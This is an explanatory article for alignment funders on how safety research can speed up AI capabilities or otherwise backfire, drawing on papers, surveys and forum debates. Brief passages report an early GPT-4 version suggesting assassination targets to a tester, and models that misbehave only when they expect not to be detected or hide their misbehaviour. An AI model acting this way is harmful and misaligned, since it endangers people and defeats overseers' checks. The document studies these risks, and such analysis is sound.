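# Avoiding harmful side effects of AI alignment work: how to choose which projects to support

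## What alignment work is and how it can do harm

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend. Much of the interest in it comes from worry that a very capable system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody gave it or by helping a user build a weapon. But a system that does what its developer wants is also a better product, which brings in customers and money and, in time, leads to more capable systems. So work meant to reduce the dangers of AI can also add to them. People who fund this work, lead teams or choose what to study next have reason to ask which projects are likely to backfire.

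### What the word means

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines alignment as the extent to which AI systems act as their developer intended. It uses the developer's intent rather than the user's because that matches practice, at least for the most advanced systems. A company that offers a chatbot to the public wants it to please customers, but only within limits the company sets. Similarly, a maker of self-driving cars would not let an owner aim one at pedestrians.

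Other researchers define alignment differently, and Guest and colleagues sort the definitions into three clusters. Minimal definitions require only that a system follow the wishes of a particular person or organisation. In a well-known 2018 definition, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, a system that misunderstands the operator is still aligned if it is trying to do what it thinks the operator wants. Maximal definitions require morally good results. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel described an agent that does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society. Hazard-focused definitions start from the failures that people want to avoid. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote in 2022 that alignment research tries to make AI less hazardous by working on problems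 such as power-seeking and dishonesty.

The choice of definition matters more here than usual. A surveillance system that tracks dissidents exactly as the government that built it wants is well aligned by the minimal definition and badly misaligned by the maximal one. Someone using a hazard-focused definition might find nothing wrong with the system itself, since it neither lies to its owners nor seizes power for itself. If alignment means moral goodness, saying that more alignment did harm is close to a contradiction, and some of the worst side effects are excluded by definition. The minimal definition suits an inquiry into side effects because it leaves open whether alignment can do harm.

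Official usage is also unsettled. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes research on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. This description mixes the minimal and hazard-focused senses of alignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI can be misaligned with the intentions or values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A funder therefore has to find out whose intentions an applicant has in mind.

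### Who directs the work

Some technical work directly makes systems more aligned, such as devising or applying a training method. Other work leaves the system as it is but might stop people from building or releasing a misaligned one. For example, researchers take a trained network apart to find the algorithms it has learned (mechanistic interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or build models to show a feared failure on a small scale (model organisms). Guest and colleagues count all of this as alignment effort, along with the money and institutional backing behind it.

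AI companies run their own alignment teams. Governments and foundations also pay for research, often together with the companies. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project. Its backers include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its funding had reached £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects in the first round. Individual researchers also steer the field, because these applicants chose their topics before any funder saw their proposals.

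### One technique, two effects

A company can turn a raw language model into a chatbot using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its staff collect several answers from the model to each question, ask people to rate them, and train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. The effect of this method depends on which answers the raters reward. Rewarding clear and useful answers makes the chatbot more helpful, so customers will pay more for it, while rewarding refusals to explain how to make a bioweapon makes it harder to misuse.

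According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it further to be less harmful. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, tried the version between these two rounds, GPT-4-early, and reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however vile. When he posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field, naming them and giving reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI planned to release this version. GPT-4-early was in one sense better aligned than the released model because it did whatever users asked, which is also why it was riskier.

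The training round that taught the model to refuse reduced the risk of misuse. It presumably also helped sales, since few firms would offer their customers a chatbot that names assassination targets. Steiner (2023) makes the general point in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* that alignment is a type of capability, because a very clever system that does not do what you want is useless.

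### The gap between capability and safety

If a project can make AI both safer and more powerful, its effect on risk depends on how much it does of each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in his essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) with two points on a scale of capability, meaning how well, and over how wide a range of tasks, an AI system can perform. The first point, which he calls the capability frontier, is the most powerful system that a developer has built or deployed so far. The second, the top of the developer's safety range, is the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

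If C is the frontier and S is the top of the safety range, the developer's margin of safety is S − C. A project that raises S by ΔS and C by ΔC widens the margin only if ΔS is larger than ΔC. For example, if C is 50 and S is 60, the margin is 10. A project that adds 4 to S and 1 to C widens the margin to 13, while one that adds 4 to S and 6 to C shrinks it to 8. Both projects make real safety progress, which the researchers could truthfully describe in a grant report, but the second leaves the developer closer to the top of the safety range.

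This is what people in the field mean by relative progress. Guest and colleagues express it as a ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities, and a short post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, presses the same idea against the habit of sorting techniques into good and bad. Most practical alignment techniques bring powerful AI somewhat nearer and also somewhat improve the chance that it goes well. On that view RLHF is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and the complaint against it is that it bought too much acceleration for the alignment it delivered. A ratio has a blind spot of its own, though, because it leaves out size. A project that adds 0.1 to S and 0.01 to C has a splendid ratio and hardly matters. One that adds 4 and 2 has a mediocre ratio and does far more good. (Nobody can actually measure either quantity in such units, which is a large part of the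 difficulty.)

Speeding up AI development also does harm that the simple subtraction leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers what happens if development runs twice as fast. Researchers then have each generation of systems for half as long before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. A project that raises C today therefore also lowers S later. The paper also points out that progress at the frontier can raise S, because safety researchers need capable systems to study and may need them as assistants.

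Carlsmith calls this a toy model. In reality, capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and there are several developers, each with its own frontier and range, so one careless company can cause a disaster even if the others behave well. Developers also need more than safety research. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave that is partly covered in toxic slime. The explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime (safety progress), a flashlight to see where it is (risk evaluation), and enough self-control to stand still until it has gone (capability restraint). An alignment project can do harm by weakening risk evaluation or capability restraint, even if it never moves the frontier.

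### Why no clean line separates the two kinds of research

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argues that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that applying the words to research causes problems. If he is right, a funder can't choose projects simply by backing those labeled alignment research and avoiding those labeled capabilities research.

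Good research has effects that nobody foresees. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life, and a real advance in understanding neural networks would probably be useful in many areas too. One of Ngo's examples is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people check AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided. These methods can catch misbehaviour and can also produce better training data. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF. Most machine-learning research fits neither label, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to help with much else.

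The grants announced by the UK AI Security Institute include one for a project that could reasonably be classed as either alignment or capabilities research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. The behaviour of their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could let developers predict and steer how a model turns out. The project will also test whether a change to the network's attention blocks, a core component of modern language models, makes training converge faster and improves performance.

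Ngo proposes sorting research by two properties instead. The first is a focus on the worst case. Ordinary machine learning raises average performance, whereas alignment researchers mostly want to prevent rare and serious misbehaviour, which may appear only when a model predicts that it won't be detected. The second is a scientific approach, in particular one that studies the inside of a network rather than cataloguing its behaviour. On a grid of these two properties, scaling (building ever larger models) is in one corner, as engineering for the average case. Agent foundations (the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason) is in the opposite corner. Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the scaling corner and alignment research as work near the agent-foundations corner. Scalable oversight is in the middle, and RLHF is one step from scaling.

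The grid is practical because a reviewer can apply it without forecasting what the world will do with the results, but it may not identify work that is safe to support. Ngo's model case of alignment research is agent foundations, and he mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for that work, kept its findings in that area secret because it thought they might advance capabilities. A commenter on Ngo's post makes a better case for the grid, arguing that research near the scaling corner is the worse choice, even if everything on the grid has some dual use, because it is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. Ngo admits that where each subfield belongs is subjective, and in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) he still counted "alignment research" among the field's vague or confused concepts.

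The properties of a project may not be enough to determine whether it helps or harms. Steiner compares AI research to the technology tree of a strategy game, in which each discovery unlocks others. He considers a finding good if giving it to everyone would improve the odds of reaching safe superintelligence before the unsafe kind, given who the other players are and what they are likely to do. By this definition, the same result could be good in one year and harmful in another. Andrew Critch similarly argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that whether a technical advance in safety helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Their argument is hard to fault, and if they are right, a funder can use a project's properties as a first filter but still has to predict how other people will use the results.

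### Four ways to backfire

Guest and colleagues name four problems that can turn an alignment effort into a net harm.

- The relative progress problem is the shrinking margin: the effort advances capabilities by more than it advances safeguards.
- The false sense of security problem arises when the effort leads companies, regulators or the public to think that the risks are lower than they are, so that they skip precautions they would otherwise take.
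- The dangerous valley problem arises when the effort makes a system safe enough for its developer to gain by releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain.
- The bad principal problem concerns the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows, the principal: if the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the system a better tool for it.

Of the four problems, only relative progress is about speed. False confidence, ill-judged releases and malicious principals would remain even if every company stopped advancing capabilities tomorrow. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) is a recent example of concern about malicious principals. It describes how the methods developers use to prevent harmful output could be, and have been, used for censorship and manipulation. Guest and colleagues list the four problems roughly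 in order of how much harm they expect from each, though they say they did not try to rank them rigorously.

They still call alignment work "extremely valuable" and want many institutions to make it a priority, because they expect that funders can avoid or reduce the four problems enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. This is an informed judgement, and they don't put figures on the benefits or the harms. They ask governments and foundations to favour projects that reduce large-scale risk (the chance of a catastrophe from accident or misuse) the most relative to how much more useful they make AI systems, mainly because companies already have strong incentives to make their systems useful.

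## Find out what companies would do anyway

Suppose a foundation pays a university group to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably, and the group succeeds. The companies that sell chatbots wanted the same thing and had their own staff working on it. If they would have succeeded six months later, the grant brought the improvement forward by only six months. The project's additionality, meaning the part of its benefit that would not have come about without the support, is then small even if the research is excellent.

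This check comes first because it can make the others pointless. A funder might spend weeks estimating how far a project would reduce risk and how far it would speed up AI, and then learn that a company had already hired a team to do it. Both estimates shrink together, since the company's version would have brought the harm as well as the benefit. (The grant still has some effect. A company that no longer has to pay for the work can put the savings into its next, more powerful model.)

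Guest and colleagues want public money to favour reducing risk over making AI more useful, partly to avoid duplicating work that companies would do anyway. They also argue that money achieves more in areas companies neglect, because more of the easy problems there are still unsolved.

### Why companies leave some of it undone

Guest and colleagues give three reasons to expect companies to spend too little on reducing large-scale risk. The most familiar is competition. A developer that spends money on preventing a catastrophe has less to spend on beating its rivals, so it may hold back even if its managers are worried.

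Progress on usefulness is also easier to see. When a model improves, users notice quickly and its benchmark scores go up. If the chance of a catastrophe falls from 2% to 1%, nobody notices, because the failure depends on rare circumstances that developers can hardly reproduce before release. A few benchmarks do address such risks. MACHIAVELLI, for example, measures how much AI agents seek power or act unethically in simulated environments.

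The third reason is that the harm falls mostly on other people. A developer may keep much of the value its system creates while bearing only a fraction of the damage from a disaster. Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to estimate either share, so we have reason to expect underinvestment but can't say how much.

Another drawback for whoever funds safety research is that rivals can use the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that research produces ideas, which spread between firms more easily than machines do. The costs also come early and don't depend on how many people benefit. A company that spent years learning to build AI with provable safety guarantees would pay for all of that work, and competitors could then copy the method for much less. Trout thinks this argument, the usual one for public research grants, applies strongly to exploratory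 safety research. It applies less to refining established methods such as RLHF, which companies already work on seriously.

Competition can also favor safety. Language models often present invented claims as fact, which puts off customers in fields such as finance, where mistakes are expensive. A company that solved this problem would have a large advantage, so Trout assumes that all AI companies are spending heavily on it. He expects market pressure to lead companies to pay for preventing frequent accidents that annoy customers, but no customer rewards a company for slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen.

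Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than his reasoning. He cites news reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. None of this measures what companies spend. Trout also works for a company that insures against AI accidents, and his article recommends making such insurance compulsory.

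### What companies publish

Published research gives a rough picture of where the companies' effort goes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and puts each in the category that fits it best. The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and ran an automated search of a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies.

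| Research area | What it tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of human judgements in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a network has learned from its internals | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
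| Honest AI | Make systems report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Show feared failures on a small scale | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned system can do | 0 |

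The first two rows account for 50 of the 80 papers. Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its standing with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback helps with all three. In that row of the table, they expect companies to prefer refinements of RLHF to more speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. So a grant for debate might add a good deal even if a grant for RLHF would add almost nothing.

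They picked out three areas that had few or no papers and in which they did not expect companies to become much more interested.

- Model organisms can embarrass the company that makes them. A deliberately deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has shown how its products could fail may find it harder to defend itself in court when one does.
- Multi-agent safety suffers because nobody knows whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together.
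- Safety by design does little for the products that companies sell now.

These counts describe past research, and they were imperfect even at the time. The keyword search missed some of Google DeepMind's work on multi-agent systems, including the Melting Pot tests, so the zero in that row is too low. Robustness is probably less neglected than its ten papers suggest, because companies have good reason to hide their defences from attackers. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues wonder whether this reflects the company's history and values more than any general commercial incentive. If it does, companies could publish far less interpretability research after a change in Anthropic's priorities.

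*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a later mapping, covers corporate and academic papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for authorship, 20% of the corporate papers in its dataset (255 of 1,272) concern safety and reliability, compared with 14% of the academic papers (438 of 3,140). Companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with little published about risks that appear after release. The study found research on the safety of AI agents notably absent despite the boom in agents. It also found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers had fallen markedly by 2024. If other companies do the same, funders will learn less and less from paper counts about what companies are doing.

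An area that companies neglect may still be well funded by others. Delaney and colleagues note that the British government's research agency ARIA had put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, one branch of safety by design. The UK AI Security Institute also has a grant programme. A funder therefore has to consider what these bodies would support, as well as what companies would do.

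The opposite mistake is to avoid every area where companies are active. Companies have good reason to develop safety evaluations, since regulators increasingly ask for the results, but they also have reason to make the tests easy to pass. Outside evaluators that depend on these companies for business may be tempted to do the same, as financial auditors sometimes are. A company's own test therefore can't replace a stricter one from an evaluator with no commercial interest in the result. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues think governments and philanthropists might support work on evaluations however much companies are already doing.

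### Alignment for the individual user

Some researchers suspect that companies will do much of what people call alignment work without any help. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten research fields scores out of 10 for how much further work in them would help prevent AI disasters on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each field was in 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

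| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
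| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The three fields ranked least helpful are also the three that Critch expected to be least neglected by 2030. Companies can't sell AI products that break down in new conditions, so they will pay for robustness. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people want, so preference learning has never lacked money. Critch also argues that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system, and that helping a system serve its user mostly helps companies release products sooner. He would rather researchers work on problems involving many people and many systems, which no single customer will pay to solve.

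Critch's forecasts looked fairly good by 2024. Learning from human feedback and interpretability, whose neglect he expected to fall to 0 and 2, were by then the two largest categories in the companies' safety research. But companies may take an interest in a subject without working on the part of it that reduces risk. Critch expected them to take up multi-agent reinforcement learning because they want fleets of AI systems that work together, but Delaney and colleagues found no company papers that were mainly about keeping such fleets safe.

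The low scores for robustness and preference learning are more contentious, and Christiano challenged them in the comments on the post. He suspected Critch of assuming that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level. If so, research on reliability brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. Its current system scores 40 for reliability and 50 for speed, and the company would normally raise each by 5 and release at 45 and 55. If outside researchers first add 6 points of reliability, the company needs only 4 more points. It might add 2 to each score and release at 48 and 52. The system then comes out sooner, but with 3 more points of reliability than it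 would have had.

Critch agreed that he was assuming something close to a fixed level. He thought reliability matters so much in release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Christiano also pointed to the standard argument for alignment research, that it makes AI systems less likely to pursue goals nobody wants. This argument doesn't depend on how companies time their releases.

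Christiano and Critch returned to the subject when discussing a story Critch had written about how AI might go wrong. Christiano pointed out that people in the story choose less aligned technology because it is more capable. If they face that trade-off, reducing the capability they must give up for alignment should lead them to choose more of it. Critch replied that companies would by default stop at the level of reliability that served their own competitive advantage, which might be well short of what humanity needs. They did not settle the matter. Critch observed that confidentiality agreements cover much of the information about companies' plans and standards, which makes it hard for funders to predict what companies will do.

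I tentatively think Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange, but only on the general point that companies trade qualities off against each other, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bar.

### Methods that companies want to use

Companies will use a safety method that also improves the product. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time given up to make a system aligned. In 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that this tax can fall below zero. Because companies will build more powerful AI anyway, the post recommends looking for methods that make systems both safer and more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading developer adopted, probably more for competitive reasons than from fear of catastrophe. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found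 that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but slightly reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Commenters doubted that the alignment tax had turned negative. One argued that a company whose raters rewarded only helpfulness would probably lose no capability, so the part of RLHF that makes a model harmless is still a tax. AE Studio replied that some methods inherently improve both, and kept RLHF as its best example. Another commenter said, and AE Studio agreed, that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than the dangerous kind. A third said that if a company knows a cheaper way to get the same increase in capability, money spent on alignment is still a cost.

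The more profitable a method is, the more likely companies are to adopt it, but also to develop it themselves. A negative tax is therefore a poor reason for a funder to give a grant. The exception is a method that would eventually be profitable but first needs years of uncertain research, with rivals free to copy the result. If Trout is right about spillovers, companies will probably invest too little in such work, and a grant could produce a method they would gladly use but would not have paid to discover.

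AE Studio's interest in the subject grew out of a survey of alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part, nearly all of whom responded to posts on two online forums. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AE Studio surveyed its members separately.) AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each respondent who had current grant funding. The alignment respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.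 Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. One critic suspected that a little-known company would attract mainly people who were less involved. AE Studio replied by citing the organisations represented and the number of funded researchers, but forum volunteers may still differ from the field as a whole.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. As a commenter noted, "some probability" could mean a tiny one, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all, so someone very worried about speeding up AI could disagree with both statements. The respondents also made their living from alignment grants, and the first statement would have ruled out much of their field's work. AE Studio suggests that the respondents think capabilities research is moving too fast for alignment work to add much to it. That may be right, but more than 60% of them supported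 pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most were worried about speed. The survey shows that few of them wanted a blanket ban on alignment work that might also advance capabilities, but it doesn't show how much acceleration they would accept.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Project X would reduce risk by 10 units, but there is an 80% chance that companies would do it anyway. Project Y would reduce risk by only 5 units, with a 10% chance that companies would do it anyway. A project's expected additional benefit is B × (1 − p), where B is its benefit and p is the chance that the benefit would come about without support.

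- For X, this is 10 × 0.2 = 2 units.
- For Y, it is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units.

Y is more than twice as good a use of the money, although X is the better project. This result depends heavily on the 80%, which is a guess about other people's plans. X would be the better use of the money if the true figure were below 55%, and an outsider could easily be wrong by that much. Before choosing, the funder would do well to ask people at the companies whether anyone is working on X, and whether their version would reduce risk or just improve the product.

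In the calculation so far, supporting X adds no benefit if companies would eventually do it anyway. Suppose instead that support would bring X forward by a year. In the 80% of cases where companies would have done it, the grant makes the results available a year earlier. If v is the share of the benefit that would be lost by waiting a year, the additional benefit becomes B × [(1 − p) + p × v].

If X would reduce risk evenly over ten years, a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefit. The grant then adds 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 units, and Y is still the better choice. But if newer systems will make X obsolete in two years, a year's delay loses half of the benefit, and the grant adds 2 + 4 = 6 units. X is then the better choice, even if support would also bring Y forward by a year, because that would raise Y only to 4.75. Bringing X forward also brings forward any effect it has on speeding up AI, and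 the funder has to weigh that against the 6 units.

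## Trace how the work could speed up AI capabilities

Weighing a project's benefit against the speed-up it causes requires some idea of how the speed-up would happen. Researchers call this speed-up a capabilities spillover or capabilities externality. A more reliable chatbot, a paper on how neural networks work internally and a public warning about catastrophe can all bring powerful AI closer, but in different ways, so a precaution against one may not work against the others. The mechanisms that Guest and colleagues describe fall into five groups: money, tools, ideas, diverted resources and attention.

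### More useful products bring in money

Besides making a product better, alignment work can lower its risks enough that the developer is willing to sell it for more purposes. This can happen even if the researchers cared only about preventing catastrophes. The developer can then spend the extra income on training a bigger model, and will also find it easier to raise capital. More users also supply more training data. Guest and colleagues add that research on how networks work internally could help companies comply with rules that require automated decisions to be explainable, which would remove another barrier to sales.

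Rivals also react to new products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its focus sharply to AI products.

People disagree about how much of this money comes from alignment. In the comments on Richard Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, accepted that progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But Marks thought that companies compete mainly on intelligence, and that a very clever model is valuable even if it is not especially well aligned. Another commenter argued that alignment is one of the main bottlenecks, because a company can't release a model it can't align.

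Both could be right at different times. If customers stay away because a model misbehaves, fixing the misbehaviour is worth a lot of money. Once the model behaves tolerably, they will probably pay more for extra ability than for further improvements in behaviour. A project's effect therefore depends on whether it fixes a fault that is holding back sales now.

### Useful systems help to build the next ones

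AI companies use their own systems to write code, suggest research ideas, monitor training runs and analyse results. When a system follows instructions more reliably, researchers can give it more of this work. They then build a better system sooner, and that system can take over even more of the work.

Part of this loop was already operating by early 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet figures showing that AI generated half of the new code at Google. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. In one early experiment, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks.

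We can't tell from any of this how much faster AI research goes. Most benchmarks test software engineering rather than the choice of what to study, and a system that scores well may not make a real team more productive. A researcher who gets code instantly still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible.

Safety researchers use the same tools, so a more trustworthy coding agent helps them too. But Chan and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may gain less, because their progress is harder to measure and work is hard to automate when its success can't be measured. Measuring safety is harder partly because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving. There is little data on whether safety teams gain as much as other teams, and Chan and colleagues want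 companies to collect it, for example by surveying their staff.

### Safety research yields technical ideas

The usual example here is Hyena, a design for language models. Most language models use a component called attention, which compares every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) proposed a replacement that needs only slightly more than twice the work when the length doubles. Guest and colleagues quote them as writing that this research "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability.

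Much of that inspiration came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an Anthropic paper that presents reverse-engineering a model's computations as a possible way to address safety problems. Induction heads are parts of a model's attention mechanism that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and later repeats "Captain", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. The paper argues that these heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. The causal evidence for this is strong in small, simplified models, but the evidence in larger ones is only correlational.

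Poli and colleagues borrowed a way of testing designs. If attention owes much of its success to induction and recall, a cheaper replacement has to be good at them too. They therefore gave candidate designs small artificial tasks, such as reading a list of paired symbols and then supplying the partner of one of them. They made the tasks harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary, and looked at where the cheaper designs fell behind attention. This led them to three properties of attention that they wanted to keep:

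- The calculation it performs changes with the text.
- It can connect any two points in the text, however far apart.
- It does not need more parameters to handle a longer text.

The mechanisms behind these properties came from other work. Hyena alternates between long convolutions, which blend each position in a text with earlier ones, and multiplication by signals computed from the text. It generalises H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), an architecture from December 2022. H3's design had also drawn on the induction heads paper, as the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out.

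Even the recall test was older than safety-motivated interpretability. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on efficient language models, traces research on this kind of recall back to 1969 and notes that researchers had tried a very similar task on several architectures of the 2010s. The interpretability work gave researchers a reason to think that the test measures something important in large language models. That is a real contribution, but smaller than the phrase "would not have been possible" suggests.

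In tests by Poli and colleagues, a Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a standard model's accuracy at predicting text while using 20% less computation in training. Hyena ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 100 times as fast on texts of about 64,000. But the Hyena language models they tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

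A later paper, *Zoology*, also used the recall task to study efficient designs. Using interpretability findings to build new architectures is called mechanistic design. One participant in the discussion under the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had reached the most capable models. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow, although a few, including attention, have kept helping. The same participant warned against taking too much comfort from this, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

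A more worried participant argued that most of the benefit from any discovery about how networks work goes to capabilities, because people can use it for either purpose and capabilities research has more people and easier problems. Someone else replied that capabilities research may benefit less because its problems are easier. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, whereas a single workable method could matter enormously for a problem nobody knows how to solve. Guest and colleagues likewise expect accidental insights to add little, since so many people are trying to build more capable AI on purpose. Hyena's history fits this view, at least for a typical finding.

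The worried participant also suggested, as a precaution, studying models' values rather than their general workings, so that any use of the findings would probably be for alignment. But research this narrow may miss problems nobody has thought to look for.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought prompting

A safety researcher may also discover a capability overhang, an ability that existing models have but nobody has drawn out. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers improves its performance on many problems without retraining. A few people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew about this well before most researchers did.

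Ngo understands that a researcher known as Janus knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream but did not publicise it widely, for fear of speeding up capabilities. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI reported pushing hard for EleutherAI, an open research group, to do the same.

Some people think the silence slowed progress drastically. They point out that AI companies began training models to reason in this way once the technique was public, and that the models became much more capable. Sceptics think the silence delayed almost nothing. They argue that the technique caught on when models became capable enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's large PaLM model in 2022. They also say that anyone would try it on a maths problem, and that people inside the companies had discussed it many times.

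Companies now build reasoning models that work through long chains of thought, so the sceptics can no longer say, as they could in 2023, that training models to reason step by step has contributed little to leading products. But the companies released these models about two years after the prompting technique became public, so they can't have been held up by not knowing about it, which favours the sceptics. The commenter who had urged silence on EleutherAI is no longer sure that doing so made any difference, or that they would do it again.

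### Resources meant for safety go to capabilities

Safety research and capabilities research need the same computers and many of the same skills, so money and people can move from one to the other without anyone committing fraud. An applicant can also describe a capabilities project as risk reduction. Guest and colleagues think this danger is greatest when a large programme defines safety vaguely, and worry about loosely sketched plans for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety.

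OpenAI's WebGPT project shows how people trained in alignment can end up contributing to capabilities. By 2021 John Schulman, a researcher at the company, was working on letting its models browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman arguing roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was on the team at the time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Not everyone at OpenAI had accepted the argument about honesty, and the commenter who had urged silence on EleutherAI recalls telling the people involved that it was a bad one.

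OpenAI might have built ChatGPT just as quickly with other staff. Similarly, Marks says companies can often assign alignment work on commercial models to people who aren't mainly motivated by safety. But this also means that when a safety researcher does routine product work, the company can move an engineer to the next model.

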